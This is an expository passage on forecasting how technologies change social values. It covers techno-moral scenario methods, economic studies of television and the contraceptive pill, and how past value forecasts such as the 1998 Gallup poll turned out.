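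Danaher's sketch of part of the space of possible values adapts a theory by the historian Ian Morris, who argued that values depend on how a society gets its energy. In Morris's account, foragers share food and are fairly equal because they can't control their supply. Farmers accept more inequality, partly because farming before machines relied on forced labour, and they restrict women's sexuality because they want to pass on land within the family. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour political and gender equality. Danaher replaces energy with intelligence. He draws a triangle whose corners are societies that give priority to individual, collective or artificial intelligence. Each corner has values that protect its kind of intelligence, and real societies fall somewhere inside the triangle. The model implies conditional forecasts, such as that a society that promotes tools for individual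 problem-solving should come to value self-reliance more. These forecasts don't include the size or timing of the change, and Danaher calls the model informed speculation.

In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) objects that Danaher has no proper test for excluding far-fetched possibilities. Danaher gives the example of a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, which he dismisses as implausible. Hopster agrees but wants to know why it is implausible. Hopster also thinks Danaher's range of possibilities is too narrow in one respect. Danaher draws on existing philosophical lists of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and Hopster doubts that sustainability can be reduced to the goods on those lists.

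Hopster's answer is to look for *realistic possibilities*. A change in values is realistic if it passes two tests:

1. It is compatible with everything we know about the present world.
2. Something positive speaks for it, such as a well-understood mechanism that could bring it about or a precedent in history.

The knee-scratching world passes the first test but fails the second. A revival of chastity as an important value would pass both, since Western societies valued chastity highly until the 1960s. The range of realistic possibilities also changes over time, because each change brings some possibilities closer and makes others more remote.

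The second test is an improvement, but it can exclude things that later happen. A forecaster in 1950 who asked whether contraception would make births outside marriage respectable could have found a well-understood mechanism for the opposite, since contraception prevents births. The mechanism Adshade describes would have seemed far-fetched until somebody thought it through. The test depends on what forecasters know and can imagine, as Hopster accepts when he defines realistic possibilities by "the best of our knowledge".

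Even this test may leave too many possibilities to consider, so Hopster recommends that people who want to guide the design of a technology start with the changes in values that would do the most harm, check whether these are realistic, and then make the design adaptable. He takes the idea from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called a collapse of the Atlantic Gulf Stream this century "highly unlikely", but Hopster argues that planners should still consider it because it would be so harmful. Some climate researchers now write "storylines", which describe a plausible course of events without giving it a probability.

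Leaving out probabilities makes it hard to decide how much to spend on precautions. Suppose an adaptable design costs an extra 10 million euros and would prevent a loss of 100 million if people's values changed in a certain way. It pays off on average only if the chance of that change is above 10%. A change with a 1% chance and one with a 40% chance might both be realistic, but only the second would justify the expense. Hopster could reply that nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 40% chance when predicting changes in values, but scored forecasts could test that claim.

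### How to write a techno-moral scenario

Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink set out the most detailed method in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009). According to a project page from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, technologists' assessments usually shaped ordinary scenarios, so their moral side was haphazard. These scenarios also tended to describe societies without disputes, and often assumed that technology would not change people's moral beliefs.

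Behind the method is a view of how morality normally works. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, argues that people mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. A new technology unsettles a routine, people argue about what to do, and the argument may end in a new routine. A techno-moral scenario tells this story in advance, in four stages:

1. Describe people's moral routines before the technology arrives.
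2. Introduce the technology, along with the promises its supporters are likely to make.
3. Work out the objections and the replies to them.
4. Imagine how the controversy might end.

The same arguments tend to recur in disputes about new technologies, so a scenario writer can draw on earlier debates. People argue about consequences, rights and duties, justice, and the good life. Supporters often say that society has already accepted something similar, and opponents warn of a slippery slope.

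Swierstra and colleagues try this out on an imaginary pill that lets people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. They begin with two ways of talking about obesity in the Netherlands. Some people blame it on weak will and think everyone has a duty to stay healthy. Policymakers and scientists tend to blame people's surroundings and want the state to make healthy living easier.

Then the pill arrives, and its makers promise that it will cure obesity and save society money. They say everyone has a right to take it and that its price will fall, even if only the rich can afford it at first. They also present it as another step in freeing humanity from nature. The pill bypasses both willpower and social reform, though it looks like a neutral way to reach a goal everyone shares.

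In the third stage, both camps object. The moralists say that a slim body deserved respect because it showed self-control, and means little if anyone can buy one. They may add that people who depend on a drug are not really autonomous. The reformers worry that poorer people, who suffer most from obesity, won't get the pill, and that the rich, once protected, will lose interest in improving everyone else's surroundings. Some reformers also say that a person who needs permanent medication isn't healthy.

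The pill's supporters reply to the moralists that autonomy means letting people make their own choices, and that self-control was only the best method available before there was a better medical one. They reply to the reformers that wealthy volunteers can test the pill first and that, if it works, justice requires making it available to everybody.

The ending depends on which moral principles are robust enough to survive the dispute. Swierstra and colleagues suggest looking for ones that have already proved useful in many settings. One is autonomy, an idea people used to describe the position of Italian city-states in the fifteenth century, and which later became important in religious disputes, Kant's philosophy and medical ethics. Another is the principle of not doing harm, which Swierstra and colleagues say blocked experiments in human reproductive cloning. A full study would offer several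 endings. In one, people change the technology to fit their morals, for instance by passing a law that restricts the pill to patients with a serious illness. In another, they change their morals to fit the technology, for instance by no longer admiring self-control over food. In a third, they do some of both.

The scenario's best feature is that it treats the two camps separately, which lets it explain why people who disagree about obesity could oppose the same drug. A simpler forecast might have said only that "the public" would accept or reject the pill. The ending is the weakest part. Autonomy may well survive, but in the third stage the moralists, the reformers and the pill's supporters all appeal to it, so predicting its survival does not tell us whose interpretation will prevail.

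### Preparation instead of prediction

All these writers deny that they are trying to predict the future. Swierstra and colleagues say their aim is "to stimulate the moral imagination, not to produce truth", and they welcome different stories from other people using the method. Danaher compares axiological futurism to scenario planning. Hopster says that past attempts to predict complex social changes have been hubristic, and that imagining several futures at least avoids tunnel vision.

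This is a fair reply to the complaint that a particular scenario did not come true. A fire drill can be useful even if there is never a fire. But a drill is only worth holding because fires are more likely than most other disasters one could rehearse, and scenarios also have to be selected from a vast number of possible ones. Swierstra and colleagues require scenarios to be minimally plausible, and Hopster requires them to be realistic. Judging that a scenario meets either standard is a weak prediction about what could happen, and it can be wrong. The claim that scenarios prepare people can also be tested. Researchers could give a scenario to a randomly chosen half of a group of policymakers and see whether they noticed more of the issues that later arose than the other half did.

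Scenarios are difficult to check against later events, partly because of their design. If one ends with the technology adapting, another with morals adapting, and a third with both, nearly any outcome will match one of them. The cases behind the six mechanisms don't test the mechanisms either, because Danaher and Sætra already knew how most of those cases had turned out.

The 2009 scenario about an obesity pill can now be compared with a real drug. In 2021, American regulators approved the injected drug semaglutide for treating obesity. It only partly matches the scenario, because it mainly reduces appetite, whereas the imagined pill would let people eat as much as they liked. Researchers could still list the main moral arguments people have made about semaglutide and count how many appear in the scenario. They should also count the scenario's arguments that hardly anyone made, since a long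 enough list would include almost every argument people did make.

A high score would show only that the method can predict what people will argue about. Testing whether it can also predict their values would require a conditional forecast, for example of how much such a drug would change the share of Dutch people who regard obesity as a personal failing.

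## Measured effects of technologies on values

Checking a forecast like that requires an estimate of what the Dutch would have thought without the drug. Economists have made such estimates for a few past technologies, mostly by comparing places that got the technology early with places that got it late. Their work measures some of the mechanisms that Danaher and Sætra listed. But the data usually recorded behaviour or opinions rather than values themselves, and researchers still dispute how to interpret some of the results.

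### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, though the government had no policy of reducing births. The military regime that took power in 1964 wanted people to settle remote areas to protect the borders, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most of the country watched the evening soap operas (*novelas*) of a single network, Rede Globo.

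La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, investigated whether the novelas had contributed to the fall in births. They examined 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Several of the writers opposed the military regime and used their plots to spread new ideas, including the emancipation of women, though the plots did not explicitly deal with family planning. Practical limits also kept the families small, since a novela usually follows four or five of them and the cast becomes unmanageable if each is large.

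Globo first reached the most developed parts of Brazil, where families were already smaller, so simply comparing areas with and without its signal would have greatly overstated its effect. In an earlier version of the work, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) found that women in areas with the signal had about 0.3 fewer children on average, after allowing for the national trend. To correct for the existing differences, they compared each area with its own past and subtracted the change that was happening everywhere, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This reduced the estimate to about 0.03 children.

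The method works only if births in the areas Globo entered would otherwise have followed the same trend as births elsewhere. That is plausible because governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours. La Ferrara and colleagues also found that births in an area did not begin to fall until Globo arrived there, and that a signal in neighbouring areas had no effect on them.

The main estimate used a sample of women from the 1991 census, whose birth histories were inferred from the ages of the children living with them. Globo's signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes the study's finding that 1.6 more years of education for women was associated with a similar reduction. That is a large effect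 for a television channel in a country where the average household head had under three years of schooling. Even so, the signal accounted for only about 7% of the fall in fertility, so someone who correctly predicted the decline but attributed all of it to television would have been wrong about most of the cause.

There is also good evidence that the programmes' content mattered, not just the time people spent watching. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% probability that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. Births fell more among women close in age to the heroines. A rival network that mostly showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births.

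The census did not ask about attitudes, so it is less clear whether the novelas changed what people valued. Viewers may have come to want small families for their own sake, or they may have already wanted prosperity and come to believe that having fewer children would help them achieve it. In a study that La Ferrara and colleagues describe, a researcher asked women from middle- and lower-class backgrounds to make pictures of families on television and of ordinary families. The women showed the television families as small, rich and happy, and the ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children. Births also fell more in the years after novelas about people rising in society. Both findings fit a change in beliefs at least as well as a change in values.

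The effect on family size probably lasted, because women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later, and a woman who decides at 40 not to have another child seldom has one afterwards. In the 2008 estimates, Globo had no significant effect on births among women under 25, but it reduced births by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44. However, a smaller family is not evidence that the mother still preferred one ten years later.

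### Cable television and attitudes in India

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses a survey of rural India that, unlike the Brazilian census, recorded women's opinions. Interviewers questioned the same people in 2,700 households across 180 villages each year from 2001 to 2003. Of these villages, 91 had cable television throughout and 68 never had it. The estimates depend on the remaining 21, which got cable during the survey. Jensen and Oster compared women's answers before and after cable arrived, and used the other villages to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

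They found that after cable arrived, women were less accepting of husbands who beat their wives and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Women also had more independence and fewer pregnancies. These changes appeared within a year. The preference for sons and the acceptance of beatings are much closer to values than a birth rate is, although by Schwartz's definition an opinion about one kind of act is still an attitude rather than a value. The questions about independence mostly concerned behaviour, such as whether a woman needed permission to go to the market.

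In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results using the original files and code. They then broke down the measure of attitudes to beating, which counted how many of six reasons for it a woman would accept.

| Reason for a husband to beat his wife | Change in women who accept it, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
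|---|---|---|
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 | No |
| Her family does not give money or jewellery | −5.4 | Yes |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 | No |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 | No |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 | Yes |
| She cooks badly | −7.1 | Yes |

These changes add up to about 16 fewer acceptances per 100 women, out of a possible 600. Most of the drop was for reasons involving cooking and money, and there was no measurable change for suspected infidelity. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating for all six reasons, cable made no difference. Cable seems to have reduced the number of reasons some women accepted, but not to have increased the number of women who accepted none. A prediction that cable would make women "less tolerant of domestic violence" would be right on the first measure and wrong on the second.

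In Tamil Nadu, where a suspected dowry murder was in the news, the item about money and jewellery was changed from dowry to a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself. About 80% of women in Tamil Nadu accepted a beating for that, whereas only 3.1% had accepted one over dowry in a national survey. Without this item, the total effect falls by a third and is only marginally significant.

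Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, criticized an earlier version of the reanalysis, Iversen and Palmer-Jones's *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*. In a post on the Bank's blog, *How scientific are scientific replications?*, he called some of its tests "data mining" and quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways to construct the measure made the result insignificant. Their argument is stronger on this point, because a question about beating a wife who misuses money still measures tolerance of beatings, even if the published description of it was wrong.

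More importantly, cable seems to have had almost no effect on women without education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. The number of accepted reasons fell by 0.32 among educated women and by about 0.06 among the others. Özler complained that the earlier version tested 54 combinations of subgroups and outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance. That is a reason for caution, but the 2018 comparison is simple, and the gap between the two groups is about 2.7 times its standard error.

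Uneducated women watched less television than educated women, but the difference in viewing between villages with and without cable was similar for both groups. In households without a set, 38% of uneducated women watched at least once a week if the village had cable, against 7% if it did not. For educated women the figures were 58% and 27%. Both gaps are about 31 points, so lower viewing may not be the whole explanation. Knowing which programmes women watched might have helped to explain the difference, but the survey did not record this.

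In Brazil, by contrast, television affected less educated households more. La Ferrara and colleagues considered this unsurprising because such households had fewer other sources of information. A forecaster who applied this finding to India would have wrongly expected the largest change among less educated women, who in fact changed least.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also doubt that attitudes could change so quickly, because ordinary cable programming lacks the single clear message that can make information campaigns work fast. They suspect that something else was changing in the same villages at the same time. Comparing women with their earlier selves accounts for fixed differences between villages, but not for a new road or school that arrives along with cable. Only 21 villages gained cable, so a few such coincidences could strongly affect the results. The small number of villages also gives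 the survey little statistical power, so it would often miss a real effect of modest size, and a larger share of the effects it does find could be false alarms.

The results on women's independence held up better in the reanalysis. After cable arrived, the share of women with a say in major household purchases rose by 8 percentage points, and the share with money of their own to spend rose by 2.8 points. Women's say over their own healthcare did not measurably increase. Iversen and Palmer-Jones point out that shopping for the household can be one more duty rather than a freedom, so the increase in women's say over purchases may not mean they became more independent.

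The survey ended in 2003, at most two years after the first of the 21 villages got cable television, so it cannot show whether the new attitudes lasted.

### The pill or abortion?

The contraceptive pill should be an easier case because its history is unusually well documented. American regulators approved it in 1960, and by 1965, 41% of married women under 30 who used any contraception were taking it. Young single women mostly had to wait, because until the late 1960s no state allowed doctors to prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and the age of majority was usually above 18. The laws then changed state by state, first in California and Georgia in 1968, and then in Mississippi and Arkansas.

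In *The Power of the Pill*, Goldin and Katz (2002) used this staggered timing to estimate how the pill affected the lives of women who went to college. These women's lives had begun to change quickly around 1970. About half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before 23, compared with only about 30% of those born in 1957. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980.

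Goldin and Katz thought that the pill contributed in two ways. Directly, it let a woman start a long professional training without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy that would end her training. In typical use, about 3% of women on the pill became pregnant in a year, compared with 12% of those who relied on condoms. Indirectly, once some couples put off marriage, anyone else who waited would find more unmarried people to choose from, so waiting hurt a woman's chances of marrying well less, even if she never took the pill. Some women lost out, because men could now wait for a partner with better career prospects.

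Goldin and Katz used 1980 census data on 60,714 female graduates born between 1935 and 1957 to test whether access to the pill affected when women married. They compared women who were 18 before and after their state of birth gave minors access to the pill, and used women in other states to account for national changes. Access reduced the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points.

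Two points is a small part of a fall of about 20. But the method measures only the difference between early and late states. If the pill started a nationwide change in marriage that led women in every state to marry later, the estimate would leave out that effect because it would be part of the national trend. Women could also get around the laws, since doctors routinely prescribed the pill to those who said they were engaged, and some lied about it. Both problems would make the estimate too low.

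Abortion could make the estimate of the pill's effect too high. Five states repealed their abortion bans in 1970, and the Supreme Court made abortion legal nationwide in 1973, just as young women were getting the pill. Like the pill, abortion could allow a woman to put off marriage, because a pregnancy no longer had to end in a wedding. Goldin and Katz therefore included abortion in some of their estimates, measuring it first by whether it was legal and then by how common it was. They tried each version with and without an allowance for each state's trend.

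| What the estimate allows for | Effect of access to the pill on marriage before 23 | Effect of abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether abortion was legal | −1.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Whether abortion was legal, and state trends | −2.1 points | −1.1 points |
| How common abortion was | −1.0 point | −2.6 points |
| How common abortion was, and state trends | −2.3 points | +0.2 points |

The last two figures for abortion show the effect of a rise from none to 0.4 abortions per live birth, the average increase between the older women in the sample and the youngest. By the more cautious of the two measures of error that Goldin and Katz report, the pill's effect is statistically significant only when state trends are included, and abortion's only when they are left out. Without the trends, a new law could look effective in a state where people were already starting to marry later. With them, a real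 effect that builds up gradually, as the use of abortion did, may be counted as part of the trend.

Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, concluded that access to abortion affected when women married and had children more than access to the pill did. She rechecked the state laws and corrected how earlier researchers had dated and classified them. In an extended abstract, *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, she notes that Goldin and Katz controlled for whether abortion was legal, but not for old laws that still kept the pill from some married women in the early 1960s. Her working paper, *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?* (2012), also separates the effects of legalising abortion from those of laws that let young unmarried women consent to one. It finds that both substantially delayed marriage and motherhood, while access to the pill had little effect on either.

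The two sides agree more about sex. Myers accepts that the pill helped to bring about the sexual revolution, and Goldin and Katz found that teenagers became more sexually active in roughly the same age groups that first got the pill. But this evidence comes from trends over time, which are weaker evidence than the comparisons between states that the two sides dispute, because many other things changed as the pill spread. *More Power to the Pill* (Bailey, 2006) lists a revived women's movement, labour-saving household appliances, laws against discrimination, the civil rights movement and the unrest over Vietnam. It also found that access to the pill before 21 made women less likely to have a first child before 22 and more likely to work for pay.

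It may also be a mistake to look for separate effects of the pill and legal abortion. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, points out that contraception matters more to fertility when women can't get an abortion, and that abortion matters more when they can't get contraception. The pill would then have had a smaller effect in a country that allowed abortion than in one that banned it. A forecaster in 1960 who wanted to predict the pill's effect on marriage would also have had to predict that the Supreme Court would legalize abortion nationwide in 1973.

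Neither side measured values directly. The pill and abortion both changed the consequences of delaying marriage, so a woman who had always wanted both a career and a husband could marry at 26 rather than 22 without any change in what she wanted. The review suggests that values could change too, because a girl who knows she will be able to decide when to have children may form different ambitions long before she uses contraception.

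Goldin and Katz come closest to measuring values with two surveys of how many children women wanted. In 1963, 80% of non-Catholic female college students wanted at least three children, and 44% wanted at least four. In 1973, only 29% of women in a comparable group wanted three or more, and almost 10% wanted none. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the change the pill caused. Goldin and Katz also think the answers reflected the trade-off women were prepared to make between a family and a career. Some of the women surveyed in 1973 may have liked the idea of a large family as much as their predecessors did, but had more to give up for it.

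Disputes like this can make old forecasts hard to score. Suppose somebody had predicted in 1965 that giving young single women the pill would make them marry later. Goldin and Katz would score that forecast as correct, but Myers, writing more than fifty years after the pill went on sale, would score it as mostly wrong. Economists still disagree about this conditional forecast, though a forecast of the trend alone would be easy to score because everyone agrees that the women did marry later.

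### Whether anyone saw it coming

Bailey opens her article with a prediction that the novelist H. G. Wells made in 1931 about Margaret Sanger, who had opened the first birth control clinic in the United States. Wells expected that in a hundred years her movement would be "the most influential of all time". This was an impressive judgement about what would matter, made almost thirty years before American regulators approved the pill. Popper's argument about future discoveries did not rule out his prediction, because Wells needed to know only what people would be able to do.

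Wells's prediction is still too vague to score. He did not say which values would change, in which direction or by how much. A reader in 1931 could not have learned from it that women would marry later, want fewer children or apply to law school. Sanger herself helped bring about the technology by persuading an heiress, Katherine McCormick, in 1950 to pay for the research that led to the pill.

Young single women got access to the pill partly because most states lowered the age of majority to 18, soon after a constitutional amendment had given 18-year-olds the vote. Even a forecaster who understood the pill perfectly could easily have missed the voting reform if they followed only medicine and sexual morality.

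Some early effects of the pill went unmeasured because of the taboo on premarital sex that it was helping to weaken. The main American survey of fertility in 1970 left out unmarried women, and the researchers who ran it later explained that the difficulty of asking never-married girls about such matters had deterred them.

Brazil's military government expected television to change people. It subsidised credit for television sets and promoted the Globo network to create a national identity and control political information. It also wanted more people in remote areas, but helping Globo reach those areas probably reduced the number of children born there. The novela writers who opposed the regime had a better idea of what they were doing, since they meant to change how viewers thought about women and tradition. But they did not necessarily predict the effect on births, and the small families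 in their novelas were partly a by-product of how they built their plots. La Ferrara and colleagues trace the idea that novelas reduced fertility to studies of society and communication, citing an example from 1988, when the birth rate had already been falling for more than twenty years.

According to Iversen and Palmer-Jones, development economists and feminist scholars tended to think that attitudes to women in rural South Asia were deeply rooted, and that changing them would take education, paid work or rights to land. On Jensen and Oster's average figures for India, attitudes could change much faster than these specialists expected, though the specialists were about right for women with no education, who made up most of the sample.

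## How past forecasts of social values turned out

We can score a forecast of values only if it names a value, a date, an amount and a way of measuring it. We also need a baseline forecast that takes no insight to make, such as "nothing will change". Support for many norms moves so slowly that this baseline is often nearly right, and experts have to beat it to show any skill. Few forecasts of social values meet these conditions.

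### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1965 and 1966, philosophers, economists and sociologists met at the University of Pittsburgh to work out how technology would change American values by 2000. The philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher edited the resulting book, *Values and the Future* (1969). According to a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the project tried to predict the effects of twenty technologies, including fertility control, personality-control drugs, household robots, wide-band communications and a lifespan of 100 years.

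The project used Delphi forecasting, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's answers and then answer again. It also used a role-playing game in which two groups of planners chose which of the twenty technologies to speed up, one to maximise national output and the other to increase human freedom. Other players then judged the resulting futures while pretending to live in 2000. Those playing teenagers, the poor and the old preferred the freer world more strongly than those playing housewives, middle-class employees and the cultural elite did.

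The two groups of planners made surprisingly similar choices despite their different instructions. Reason's reviewer attributes this to values they already shared, since the participants came from places such as IBM, the RAND Corporation and the National Science Foundation. This is a problem for role-playing as a method of prediction, because somebody from RAND who plays a poor teenager in 2000 can only supply what a RAND employee of 1966 imagines such a teenager will want. However, the game may not have been meant mainly to predict values. *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1966) describes the workshop as a way to reach a moral evaluation of alternative futures.

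Rescher used answers to a questionnaire to list the values he expected to come under severe strain, among them patriotism, self-reliance, the domestic virtues and faith in progress. The reviewer read him as predicting that social accountability might gain importance, while individualism, property rights and personal liberty might lose it. These predictions are hard to check against the America of 2000 because Rescher didn't say how much each value would change or how to measure the change. He also distinguished nine types of value change, including acquiring a value, abandoning it and giving it more emphasis, so "gain importance" could mean several things.

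Rescher thought that people who hold a value are prepared to spend time, money or effort on it, so a researcher could measure the value by how much they will give up for it. The reviewer found it strange that neither Rescher nor Baier explained how to do this. Without an agreed method, two people scoring the same forecast could easily disagree. If Americans in 2000 told interviewers that liberty mattered more than ever but gave less money to defend it, Rescher's prediction would be wrong according to the interviews but right according to the donations.

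The choice of values to track also limits what a forecaster can get right. In *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* (1967), Rescher noted that a list of values and rights drawn up for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences emphasised social values and virtues of ability, and left out traditional virtues of character. A forecast based on that list would not have covered whether Americans would come to care less about chastity, for example.

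Other futurists of the period made bolder forecasts that were no easier to score. *The Futurists*, a Time magazine essay about them, called social and political changes "far harder to forecast than technological ones". The designer Buckminster Fuller believed politics would fade away once everyone had plenty. Others expected an increasingly uniform world culture to make nations friendlier.

Even technological forecasts from the 1960s are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked at a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 as likely to arrive by 2000. Judges struggled because many entries were ambiguous. Nobody had polled other experts at the time, so there was no baseline to show which forecasts were surprising and which were obvious. It was also unclear to what extent Kahn and Wiener had meant the list as a forecast. These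 problems are worse for forecasts of values, because it is usually easier to agree on whether a machine exists than on whether a value has changed.

### What Americans in 1998 expected of 2025

In 1998, Gallup and USA Today polled 1,055 Americans by telephone about life in 2025. In 2025, several outlets compared the answers with what had happened. Most of the percentages below come from Gallup's own comparison, *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, by Evans and Saad. The figures for same-sex marriage and cloning come from Upworthy's *In 1998, Americans predicted what life in 2025 would look like*.

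| Expected by 2025 | Share who expected it | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly new disease | 76% | Yes |
| Legal and commonplace same-sex marriage | 74% | Yes |
| A Black president | 69% | Yes |
| A woman president | 66% | No |
| People routinely living to 100 | 61% | No |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No |
| Online shopping replacing most stores | 56% | No |
| Most people working remotely | 52% | No |
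| Commonplace human cloning | 37% | No |
| Space travel for ordinary people | 29% | No |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No |

None of these comparisons used a formal score, but we can work one out. The majority was right on six of the eleven, while someone who had said "no" to everything would have been right on eight.

The public looks better when judged by the percentages. If we treat the share of people who expected an event as its forecast probability, and penalise the squared difference from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, the average penalty is 0.20. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25, and always answering 0% would have given 0.27. On average, 73% of people expected the events that happened and 48% expected those that didn't, so the public had some idea of which were more likely. But a share of people is not really a probability, and the test is small and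 possibly unrepresentative because it uses eleven questions that journalists later chose to write about.

Most of the questions were not about values. The one on same-sex marriage comes closest, and the public did well on it. MTV Uutiset's *Amerikkalaiset ennustivat vuonna 1998 vuotta 2025*, a Finnish report on the poll, notes that such marriages were legal in all fifty states by 2015, ten years before the forecast date. But the question was about law and practice, and the law can be more or less permissive than most people want. To forecast values, respondents would have had to predict what share of Americans would approve of same-sex marriage in a particular survey in 2025.

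The same gap affects the question about a woman president. Americans could have become entirely willing to elect one without having done so, because elections also depend on who runs and what else is happening that year. CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) reports that nearly eight in ten respondents expected less personal privacy, but they were predicting how much privacy people would have, not how much they would want. People who lose their privacy might care about it less, because they get used to being watched, or more, because it has become scarce.

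Gallup also asked directly about moral values, which 62% said would be worse by 2025. This forecast can't be scored, because the question mixed a prediction with a judgement. One respondent who expected same-sex marriage might have counted it as moral decline, while another might have welcomed it and predicted decline for some other reason. If everybody answered both questions, at least 36% predicted both same-sex marriage and worse moral values (74% + 62% − 100%), but we can't tell from their answers what they thought would get worse, or by what standard.

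### Predicting opinion from arguments

A more precise method predicts changes in opinion from the arguments people use. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) forecasts answers to General Social Survey questions on issues such as the death penalty. Its theory is that an opinion spreads if people can defend it with arguments that nearly everyone accepts as relevant.

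Studies of moral judgement have found that liberals and conservatives both care about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Conservatives also respond to arguments about authority and purity, which have little effect on liberals. If supporters of an opinion argue that the opposite view treats people unfairly, and opponents argue that the opinion offends against purity, the supporters can persuade people in both camps but the opponents can persuade only conservatives. More people will therefore move towards the opinion than away from it, even if both sides argue equally often.

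Researchers measure this by showing people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People tick the ones that support their own view on an issue, and then the ones they think the other side would use. For each widely accepted kind of argument, the researchers take the share of people who ticked it for the opinion and subtract the share who ticked it against. If 50% tick the fairness arguments for an opinion and 20% tick them against it, the difference is 0.30. The average of these differences is the opinion's *argument advantage*, *A*, which ranges from −1 to 1.

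Men and women, young and old, and even people who agree and disagree with an opinion give it roughly the same argument advantage score. So someone can support the death penalty while recognising that its opponents have the better arguments about harm.

The model then turns *A* into a yearly rate of change, *c*:

*c* = α + β*A*

The constants α and β were 0.01 and 0.23 when fitted to past trends across many opinions, using data up to 2010. The rate *c* is the yearly change in the logit of support, log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), where *y* is the share of people who hold the opinion. Using the logit keeps the forecast between 0 and 100% and slows its change near either limit. With an argument advantage of 0.20, *c* is 0.056. Over eight years, that would raise support from 50% to about 61%, or from 90% to about 93%.

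Strimling and colleagues checked how well this would have predicted 63 opinions in the 2018 GSS from four earlier years. They compared it with a forecast of no change and one that continued each opinion's past trend. The square root of each method's average squared error gives its typical error in percentage points.

| Forecast from | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
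| 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Forecasts that extended past trends beat forecasts of no change every time, so opinions on these issues tended to keep moving in the same direction. The argument model was more accurate than the trend in forecasts from 2010, 2012 and 2014. Over two years it was no better than the trend, which is unsurprising because opinion moves little in that time and survey noise hides much of the movement. If each survey had 1,500 respondents, sampling error alone would produce a typical error of about 1.8 points in the measured change for an opinion near 50%.

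The model beat the trend even though it ignores most of what is particular to an issue. It gives the same forecast for two opinions with the same support and the same argument advantage, even if one has been rising for decades and the other falling. Ignoring most of an issue's history made the forecasts better because that history contains more noise than the general relationship between arguments and change.

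But these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The theory had already explained historical trends in American opinion, so 2018 was not a fresh test of it. All four sets of forecasts also predicted results from the same survey, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent successes. The model also gives each opinion the same argument score whatever year the forecast starts from, although people may have argued about some of these issues differently in 2010.

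Strimling and colleagues therefore also published forecasts for 102 opinions at two-year intervals from 2020 to 2030, before the 2020 survey data came out. This is a much better test, though the later forecasts can't be scored yet. They compared the 2020 forecasts with an assumption of no change since 2018. That baseline is too easy to beat, since continuing past trends had already beaten it. The argument model and the trend were also indistinguishable over two years in the earlier check, so the forecasts for 2028 and 2030 should be much more informative about whether arguments drive opinion.

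### Generational replacement

If Inglehart was right that values change mostly because younger generations replace older ones, a forecaster can predict part of that change from differences between age groups in today's surveys. This doesn't require predicting how any individual's values will change, which may be harder.

Suppose that over twenty years a third of adults die and are replaced by the same number of young people reaching adulthood. If 40% of those who die support a norm, 70% of the new adults support it, and nobody else changes their mind, overall support rises by 10 points (a third of 30). The 40% comes from a survey of older people. The 70% is less certain because many of those future adults are still children, but the views of today's youngest adults provide a reasonable guess.

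This also limits how fast values can change through generational replacement alone. In the example, about 1.7% of adults are replaced each year, so even if every departing adult opposed a norm and every new one supported it, support could rise by only about 1.7 points a year. A forecast based only on this replacement would have missed the rapid change in attitudes that seemed to follow cable television in rural India.

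The harder problem is that young people may differ from old people only because they are young. In the example, perhaps everyone supports the norm at 20 and many give it up by 70. The new adults would then give it up at the same ages as their grandparents did, and overall support would not rise. A single survey would show the same results whether the difference came from age or from a lasting change between generations. Researchers need to survey people born in the same years repeatedly over decades to see whether they keep their views as they get older.

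### Social scientists against simple statistics

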